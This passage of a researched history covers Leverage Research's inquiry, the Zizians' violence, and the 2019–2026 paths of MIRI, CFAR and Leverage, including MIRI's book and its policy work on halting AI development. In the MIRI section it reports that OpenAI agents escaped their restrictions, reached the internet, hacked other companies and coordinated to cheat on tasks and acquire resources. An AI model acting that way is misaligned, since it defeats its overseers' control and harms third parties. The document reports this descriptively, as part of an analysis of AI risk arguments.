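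The choice leaves out the possibility that a small circle of friends, rather than the employer, made the difference. Alexander's explanation and Taylor's can also both be partly right. Someone who fears that a careless sentence could end the world may be especially vulnerable to drugs, lack of sleep and friends who say that the institutions around them are corrupt. Nobody counted how many people belonged to the circle around MIRI and CFAR, so the cases cannot show whether breakdowns were more common there than among other young people under similar strain. Taylor warned that the cases were hard to attribute to the organisations, since several of the people had never worked for them.

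### Cathleen's defence and the 2022 inquiry

The longest defence of Leverage came from a former employee who published under her first name, Cathleen. She wrote about her own years there and the value of attempting hard things, and acknowledged that she was not directly answering the claims against Leverage. She argued that anyone who seriously tried to understand the mind was likely to discover "very strange things along the way". One reader was glad to have an ordinary picture of daily life there to compare with Curzi's.

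Her argument explains why intelligent people kept going when the results became bizarre. It can't show that they had discovered anything, because the methods themselves could have produced the strange experiences. Jeff Kaufman, who drew on her essay among other sources, thought Leverage's main problem was that it had turned inward. After Connection Theory was poorly received, Leverage stopped treating publication as a way to get useful criticism, and its shared beliefs moved further and further from everyone else's.

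Leverage published the findings of its own inquiry in 2022. The report attributed many of the bad experiences to "a complex, emotionally intense, and unusual project" and to the difficulty of psychological self-improvement. It focused on structural problems rather than individuals. Some former members who had taken part in the inquiry, including Emily Crotteau and James Dama, were bitterly disappointed. They had hoped to help hold the organisation to account, and told Laurenson that the result "whitewashed" Leverage 1.0.

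The report's general conclusion makes harm sound like a natural risk of ambitious work. Crotteau had warned colleagues about the side effects of bodywork a year before the end, and Anders had rebuked her. The difficulty of self-improvement does not explain that rebuke, which was a leader's decision. But many of Leverage's problems were structural, such as having the same people as managers, housemates and therapists. One former acquaintance of the group thought fixing those problems was a reasonable priority.

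This acquaintance also thought it plausible that three to five of about 45 members, roughly one in ten, had had extremely negative experiences. But some people with mainly bad experiences had refused to speak to the investigators, and the acquaintance thought the report gave this too little weight. With only 15 interviews, leaving out even a few of the worst affected could change the findings considerably. Their refusal also suggests that they did not trust an investigation led by an insider.

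### How reliable is Laurenson's report?

Laurenson's article of July 2026 is far more detailed than any earlier account, and critics have attacked its independence and emphasis. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she explains how she wrote it. *New York* magazine commissioned the article in 2024, but she withdrew it two years later, after about a dozen drafts. She had come to feel that the magazine could not publish a version without "a subtle hostility" towards Leverage and towards a spiritual outlook she shares.

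She then hired two professional fact-checkers, Angely Mercado and Dale Brauner, and had a lawyer review the text. She recorded her interviews, including 16 with Anders, and did not let anyone in the article read it in advance. These are good safeguards against false statements and invented quotations, but they do much less to check what a writer chooses to include. Laurenson accepts that fact-checking cannot correct a slanted framing.

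She had close personal ties to some of the people she was reporting on. Dama was a friend, several members had supported her during a family court case, and she had briefly worked with Anders on an unpaid project to help former members tell their stories. While reporting, she refused offers of significant sums from members, but accepted a small amount for helping with a coaching programme that Crotteau and another source had developed. She also recognised that former members might fund her work in future. Many sources would probably not have spoken to her without these relationships, but the relationships also gave her reasons to be gentle.

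The grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund was $35,000. Laurenson expected fact-checking and other costs to take at most $15,000, leaving her at least $20,000, more than twice the $9,500 the magazine had agreed to pay. Jaan Tallinn had given money to both the fund and Leverage. Laurenson says that somebody else contacted her about the grant, that as far as she knows she has never dealt with Tallinn, and that she was told he had no part in the decision.

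David Z. Morris, who wrote a critical book about effective altruism and the FTX fraud, called the article "paid propaganda" in *Crying Through the Walls*. He argued that Laurenson had taken money from a backer of her subject and accepted Leverage's view of its own importance. He doubted that a critic of Leverage could have got a similar grant. He also thought she ended with an approving account of former members' careers without facing the harm she had just described.

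The conflict of interest is real, but "propaganda" does not fit the article's contents, which include Anders's secret affair with a colleague, a formal complaint of sexual abuse against another leader, and statements by Dama and Crotteau that they have not fully recovered. The grant also came after most of the reporting and writing. Morris is not always careful with the evidence either. He presents bodywork as a detail first reported by Laurenson, although BayAreaHuman had described it in 2021, and he mixes his criticism of the article with a good deal of personal dislike for its author.

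Another hostile review, in the newsletter Today in Tabs, argued that a journalist's first duty is to readers, not friends. It suggested that Leverage might have closed for lack of money, on the slight evidence that it closed on the last day of a financial quarter. The review also said that, according to Laurenson, no one seemed to have suffered permanent harm. But her article reports that Dama still has panic attacks so severe that he can't drive.

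Oliver Habryka's criticism is harder to dismiss because he had worked alongside Leverage and accepted nearly all of the article's facts. He called it "mediocre" and recommended it for its facts but not for a fair overall picture. He thought it portrayed Leverage as falling apart through nobody's fault, because its members had stumbled on ancient magic. It left out the alleged takeover of CEA and, he wrote, a great many lies by Leverage's staff. Laurenson does report faults by Anders and others, but she says her spiritual beliefs shaped how she framed the story, which supports part of Habryka's complaint.

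The accounts disagree most directly about psychosis. Curzi had written that at least one person had "a full-on psychic break", and Laurenson thinks she meant a psychotic break. Laurenson contacted the person she thought Curzi most likely meant, who denied it and said they had talked strangely because everyone in the programme did. The person's boss remembered them working normally. Laurenson also knew of nobody who claimed that a professional had diagnosed a psychotic break at Leverage, and she concluded that there was "little evidence" of one. Habryka wrote that several people had clearly had what he would call a psychotic break.

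Laurenson's inquiries cast doubt on the particular case that Curzi seems to have had in mind, but they don't show whether there were others. The lack of a diagnosis proves little, because the group treated its own members, and a boss's impression isn't decisive either. In the comments on *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, someone recalled an acquaintance who said that God was talking to him through his cereal box. A friend took this for a metaphor, but a psychiatrist agreed that the man was having a psychotic episode. Illness is even easier to miss in a group where strange talk is normal. Habryka gave no names or symptoms. It is well established that people at Leverage had panic attacks, paralysing fear and beliefs about invading entities, but the claim that any of them was psychotic remains unproven.

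### The Zizians

A much smaller group, the Zizians, turned violent. They were a loose set of vegan, anarchist transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome human limits) around a blogger known as Ziz. They broke with the community around CFAR because they considered it corrupt. Taylor, who had also thought CFAR corrupt and had tried to start her own group, believed the Zizians attracted people with an extreme fear of doing wrong and did nothing to ease that fear. She linked the group to the suicides of two long-time LessWrong contributors. Alexander regarded the Zizians as an offshoot of Vassar's circle, but expected both groups to deny this.

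In November 2019 four masked protesters handed out pamphlets criticising MIRI and CFAR at CFAR's alumni reunion. Staff at the camp hosting the event called the police, who sent an armed tactical team and arrested the protesters. Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had falsely told the police that the group had a gun. She later wrote that the camp's administrators had made the call, although a CFAR executive had contacted the police about the group before. Two years after the protest, those arrested could still receive long jail sentences.

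By 2025 reporters had linked the Zizians to six violent deaths. Brennan describes a katana attack on the group's landlord and a gunfight with law enforcement. Maximilian Snyder was accused of murdering Curtis Lind, the main witness in a case against several members. Snyder seems to have had little contact with Ziz before his arrest, beyond reading Ziz's blog. Brennan wrote in August 2025, when the murder charge was still an allegation, so the article does not cover later developments in the criminal cases.

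Brennan attributes the violence mainly to the Zizians' version of decision theory, which held that one should always escalate when threatened. The reasoning is partly sound, because people have less to gain from threatening someone known never to give in. But this helps only if the other side can predict the response and is free to back down, and a police officer who has never heard of the theory will not predict the response or back down. Brennan's explanation is partly guesswork, since there were no former Zizians to interview, but the group had argued for this view for years before anyone died.

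The Zizians were therefore connected to MIRI and CFAR through people, ideas and a grievance. They came from the same community, and MIRI's researchers had studied how idealised agents should respond to extortion. Taylor, who had worked on such questions, recalled applying them to her paranoid fear that a MIRI executive would kill her. But mathematical results about programs that can predict each other do not imply that anyone should attack a landlord. There is no evidence that MIRI, CFAR or Leverage directed, funded or approved of the violence, and the group's first public protest had targeted MIRI and CFAR.

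## 2019–2026: What became of the three organisations

### MIRI turns from research to politics

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had accepted that their private research had largely failed, but they had no new plan. They spent the next two years looking for one, debating other researchers and writing about why they thought the outlook was so bad. They also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. But it began by stating that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

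Malo Bourgon, who had worked at MIRI longer than anyone except Yudkowsky, took over the senior role from Soares in 2023. Bourgon became chief executive, and Soares moved from executive director to president. MIRI said the change partly reflected how it already worked, since Bourgon had handled much of the daily management for years. In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon explained why it was also changing direction.

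MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, were more capable than some of its staff had expected, so dangerous AI might need few further discoveries. In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how many years it would take AI to match people across most kinds of work. The median answer was nine years, and one researcher said 52.

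At the same time, political action looked less hopeless than before. MIRI had put more hope in research, despite its slow progress, because it thought an enforceable worldwide agreement would be so difficult. Then *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite ban on large training runs, which was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was. Bourgon still considered policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he knew of no plan with a better chance.

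MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the organisation's new top priority. MIRI wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments would not agree yet, they could at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that people were clever enough to solve alignment. They thought humanity should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by copying minds into computers, and leave the problem to the enhanced people. One reader replied that such enhancement was probably many decades away, whereas dangerous AI might arrive within a few years. If so, their plan would need a very long halt.

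Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was better suited to research than to campaigning and should produce technical arguments and safety standards for regulators, government scientists and AI companies. She did not expect much regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, no countries have agreed to the halt MIRI wants, but this doesn't show that her approach would have achieved more.

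### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book for a general audience on 16 September 2025. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* in Astral Codex Ten describes it as a bet that the public was tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. In the first part they argue that AI is dangerous, in the second they tell a story of how a disaster might happen, and in the third they discuss what to do.

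A central idea of the book is that modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers train a system until it performs well, without specifying its goals or fully understanding the result. The same worry about gradient descent led MIRI to look for a different basis for AI in 2017, and the book explains it for readers who don't know the term.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its supporters included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Journalists were more divided, as MIRI (2025) acknowledged. In a *Guardian* review, Shariatmadari (2025) noted that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky himself once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he added that someone can be overconfident and inconsistent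 and still be right. Yudkowsky's record is a reason to examine the book's argument closely.

In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine *Reason*, Chilson (2026) complained that the book made an extraordinary claim and supported it with a chain of thought experiments. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, treated the book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom and wrote an essay attacking such stories as unfalsifiable. Mechanize has a point, because if the book is right, the only direct test of its thesis would kill everyone. Readers can still check some steps in the argument, such as the claim that developers can't reliably control what their systems try to do.

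A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien described new evidence about that step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). In May 2026 AI agents at OpenAI began to escape their restrictions and get onto the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. The agents also coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This is strong evidence that a leading company could not control the systems it had trained, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which also depends on how much more capable AI becomes and whether control improves with it.

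According to MIRI, several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. MIRI calls these signs promising but thinks it is too early to judge the book's political effect. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

### Planning how a halt would work

In 2024 MIRI started a technical governance team to work out how countries could stop the development of superintelligence and check that others had stopped too. The team studies whether the specialised chips used to train the most advanced AI can be monitored, how to make the monitoring tamper-proof and what laws it would need. If inspectors can find out where these chips are and what they are being used for, a government has less reason to fear that a rival is cheating.

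In late 2025 the team published a comparison of four ways the world might govern advanced AI, and a sample treaty. The team concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That ranking depends heavily on MIRI's view that alignment will probably fail, so a reader more optimistic about alignment could accept the rest of the analysis and choose a different option. The treaty's terms look workable, but that doesn't show that any government would sign them.

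It is unclear whether China would agree. Joe Rogero, a writer at MIRI, collected statements made since 2017 by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, which MIRI updated on 13 October 2026. The statements show that China is willing to discuss the subject, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would give up, because a government can easily express interest in cooperation.

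When Bourgon announced the new strategy, a reader asked whether a research institute could make a difference in politics. Policymakers and their advisers have at least heard from MIRI since then. In November 2025 Bourgon gave evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a governance researcher, spoke to the scientific advisers of the UN secretary-general. The team also took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. In early 2026 it ran a research fellowship, which was announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*. That summer it had six papers accepted for a workshop at a machine learning conference in Seoul.

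### AI StopWatch and the rest of MIRI's work in 2026

In May 2026 members of MIRI's communications team launched AI StopWatch, a news service that publishes two to five short items a day, with a daily digest and podcast. Howe explains in *Against the AI Framing Multiverse* that he wanted something he could recommend to his mother or his representative in Congress. He thought ordinary readers could not form a clear picture of AI because news stories made incompatible assumptions, such as that it threatened every job or that it was a useless fraud.

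Howe, a former teacher, had gathered about 3,400 articles and other items over six months. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, pick out up to four unstated assumptions in each and group them every week. He found that particular assumptions emerged in response to particular events. When somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, stories that took extinction seriously increased slightly, but stories dismissing such fears soon outnumbered them. Howe calls his method crude and advises readers not to rely heavily on the charts.

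StopWatch does not try to be neutral. Its slogan is "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", though it also covers jobs, privacy and robots. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) explains that honest coverage of these subjects may make readers more willing to listen to MIRI about extinction. Stating this purpose openly makes the outlet easier to judge, but the purpose will still influence which stories it covers.

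In another memo, Rogero explained to policymakers what it meant that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help. MIRI also published an article in *The Hill*, a political newspaper, asking the US government to lead a worldwide halt. Soares continued to give talks and interviews. *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (Tech Times UK, 28 October 2026) reported that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years.

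By then the heads of several AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees had called for a possible slowdown. In an autumn update, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun. MIRI had argued for this for years, but people were also worried by the escaped agents and rapidly improving models, so it is uncertain how much credit MIRI deserves.

As of spring 2026, MIRI's *Team* page lists 26 people. Bourgon leads the organisation, Soares is president, Alex Vermeer is chief operating officer and Jimmy Rintjema is chief financial officer. Yudkowsky remains on the staff and the board. Benya Fallenstein, who helped write the first research agenda in 2014, is still a researcher, but MIRI now supports only a small amount of alignment research. Its 2026 budget included about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and most of the research money was for governance.

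### Why CFAR's workshops stopped

CFAR held about 60 workshops and retreats between 2012 and early 2020, when the pandemic halted them. It ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, but then held none of its main workshops for three years. That break was too long for the pandemic to explain, and CFAR's *About* attributes it to "narrative bankruptcy". Salamon has since described in more detail how she stopped believing in the way CFAR worked.

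In *What's going on at CFAR?*, CFAR's appeal to supporters at the end of 2025, Salamon writes that she had been constantly frightened about AI. At workshops she took most interest in people who might do AI safety research, give money or spread rationalist culture, and was too tired to care about those with unfamiliar skills. Other leaders in the community did the same, so the community grew narrower. Many of the staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and some used CFAR's techniques to push colleagues to do even more. Salamon says that, although drugs were not involved, the staff's working relationships were damaged like those in a touring band.

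In 2020 she concluded that an organisation should not ask people to make large sacrifices for a distant benefit that nobody can check. A CFAR instructor might work for years without learning whether the workshops had made AI any safer. The lawyer who criticised CFAR's new focus in 2016 had made nearly the same point.

Her conclusion also removed CFAR's main source of income. Most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they believed it would help in some other way. Many participants had paid because they thought the workshop would make them better effective altruists. CFAR no longer makes either promise, and Salamon says she would rather close it than go back to the old approach.

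### A smaller CFAR and its relation to Lightcone

CFAR used to employ full-time instructors but now pays a part-time group by the hour. It has no office and expected to spend about $72,000 on administration in 2026. Salamon thinks part-time work is healthier, and that staff with other jobs can discuss closing CFAR without fearing for their livelihoods. CFAR still owns a retreat house at Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. It expected the house to cost about $285,000 in 2026 and to bring in $200,000 from other groups.

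These sums are tiny compared with those on CFAR's tax returns, which have also covered Lightcone Infrastructure and other projects. Lightcone grew out of the team that rebuilt LessWrong. It runs the site and Lighthaven, an events venue in Berkeley, and has its own leaders and donors. When CFAR announced its return in September 2025, it suggested Lightcone to people who wanted to support the rationality movement but reminded them that Lightcone "is not CFAR".

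Lightcone has taken over much of CFAR's former role in the community. CFAR had hoped its workshops would teach the many newcomers to effective altruism a common vocabulary, with terms such as "double crux". Salamon thinks Lightcone now does this "spectacularly", and she was giving it $10,000 of her own money. The two organisations sometimes share space. An organiser of Inkhaven, a writing residency at Lighthaven, took its participants to Bodega Bay for a weekend and recommended the house there to others.

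### The workshops return

After a small trial in June 2025, CFAR planned two full workshops, the first of them in California from 5 to 9 November. CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* calls the November workshop the first main one since 2022. CFAR kept the old format, with about 25 participants living together for four and a half days. The price now depended on income, from $2,000 to $5,000 for most people. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the" Center, because it no longer wanted to seem like the official home of rationality.

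About two-thirds of the material was familiar, including goal factoring and trigger-action plans. The rest covered subjects such as pride in skilled work and where people find the energy for difficult tasks. Participants could also keep a "surprise log" of their unexpected reactions. The new material was mainly meant to stop people from forcing techniques on themselves.

The larger change was in how instructors treated participants. Salamon wanted people to try small experiments and trust their own judgement instead of doing as CFAR told them. She argues that people who get used to following strange instructions about their own minds may later follow a cult leader, and says she speaks from experience. On the last day, participants spent three and a half hours on an exercise called Questing. One person worked on a problem of their choice for ten minutes while a "sidekick" helped as directed,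 and then they swapped. Similar exercises had left many people feeling hurried or attacked, but this one got the best ratings of the workshop.

Salamon says she felt relaxed around the participants, and another instructor reported liking them for the first time instead of feeling "at war". These signs about the mood are encouraging, but they come from the organisers and from surveys that participants filled in before going home. For its 2015 study, which had its own limits, CFAR asked people a year later what had changed. In September 2025 CFAR was still asking readers for ideas about what data to collect.

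One reader asked how the new CFAR differed from the many retreats that promise to remove emotional blocks. Salamon answered that it combined attention to feelings and intuition with careful reasoning about which habits of thought lead to true beliefs. This would distinguish it from most such retreats, if CFAR can show that its participants come to believe more true things.

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's former curriculum director, advised people not to go. In the comments on CFAR's September announcement, Sabien wrote that certain staff had not reliably put participants' interests first and sometimes had undisclosed plans for them. Sabien thought this had not been a problem for at least 95 percent of participants, but did not trust that people who had failed repeatedly, in new ways each time, had changed. Another reader asked for specific incidents, since nobody can answer or investigate a general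 warning.

Salamon's account supports part of this, because she admits that she valued people for what they could do for AI safety. The warning is still hard to weigh without names or events. Most of the former colleagues and friends she heard from welcomed the return. CFAR did take one kind of harm seriously from the start, telling people with a history of mania or psychosis that they should probably stay away, or at least consult a psychiatrist first. It also asked everyone to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home.

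The November workshop lost about $28,400. CFAR held the second near Austin, Texas, in January 2026 and hoped to run about four that year, compared with eight or nine in its busiest years. It then announced another in the San Francisco Bay Area for 30 September to 4 October. The announcement mentioned only the two earlier workshops, so CFAR was behind its plan.

### Leverage after 2019

Leverage also became much smaller. In September 2021, Hesketh-Rowe described it as a four-person team working remotely on three programmes. In the largest, researchers wrote detailed case studies of early discoveries, starting with electricity, to learn how a field develops from scattered, uncertain experiments into a reliable science, the model Anders had hoped to follow in psychology. They hoped this work would help struggling fields today, especially in the social sciences.

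In a second programme, Leverage looked for obstacles that slow science and technology. In June 2021 it helped organise a workshop in Denver, where Peter Thiel, the economist Tyler Cowen and the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison gave the main talks. Leverage says a conversation there led to Impetus Grants, a fund for research on ageing that received at least $26 million. Leverage did not provide the money or run the research. Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that Cowen runs, gave Leverage $50,000 for its own work on these obstacles.

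The third programme continued Leverage's earlier psychology work more cautiously. Leverage planned to give the public a "starter pack" of belief reporting and simple charting, along with a list of their known dangers. It took the idea from Petrus Peregrinus's writing on magnets in 1269 and William Gilbert's on electricity in 1600, which described experiments that readers could repeat. Critics had wanted outside testing since 2012. But other people cannot observe what someone feels during belief reporting the way they can watch a magnet move, so a starter pack could not resolve much about whether the techniques worked without controlled studies.

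Leverage has remained small, and its tax return for 2024 shows debts greater than its assets.

### What former members of Leverage built

Nevin Freeman co-founded Reserve, a cryptocurrency project that aimed to give people in countries with high inflation a more stable way to hold money. He had hoped the project would support everyone at Leverage. Jonah Bennett co-founded *Palladium*, a magazine that covers politics and how societies govern themselves. Samo Burja founded Bismarck Analysis, a consultancy that studies institutions and industries. Emily Crotteau went into private coaching.

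Leverage clearly attracted people who could start things, as Anders had hoped. It is much less clear that its training gave them this ability, since Burja and Freeman both arrived with relevant experience. The coaching business depends most directly on what Leverage taught, but its results are also the hardest for an outsider to check.

### The ties that remain

MIRI and CFAR are still linked through Salamon, who leads CFAR and sits on MIRI's board. But CFAR no longer sets out to recruit AI researchers, and its plans include no successor to the summer fellows programme that once linked the two organisations. Sabien, one of CFAR's sharpest critics, has moved from CFAR to writing for MIRI. He announced MIRI's December 2025 search for communications staff and helped with the book's anniversary article.

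Other former staff have stayed in AI safety outside MIRI and CFAR. Oliver Habryka, once an intern at Leverage, runs Lightcone. In 2025, Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, was still publishing research on trust between AI systems and their successors.

Leverage has no comparable link to MIRI or CFAR. It hosted a large LessWrong gathering in Brooklyn in February 2012, but by 2021 it had withdrawn from the rationalist community. Its remaining ties are mostly personal. For example, Bourgon thanked Matthew Fallshaw, who led Leverage's inquiry, for his thoughts on MIRI's new strategy.

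Some older friendships also survive around CFAR. Zvi Mowshowitz, who ran MetaMed, helped edit CFAR's 2025 fundraising appeal. Valentine Smith, one of CFAR's founders, has worked with Salamon for two years at LARC/Bramble, a small offshoot of CFAR. CFAR had said in about 2018 that he would hold no further staff or volunteer roles, but it is now considering him as an instructor again. Salamon announced this in the appeal so that anyone who objected could decline to donate. She also credits Michael Vassar with helping to change her mind in 2020. She would not want him at an introductory workshop, though she might invite him to a reunion.
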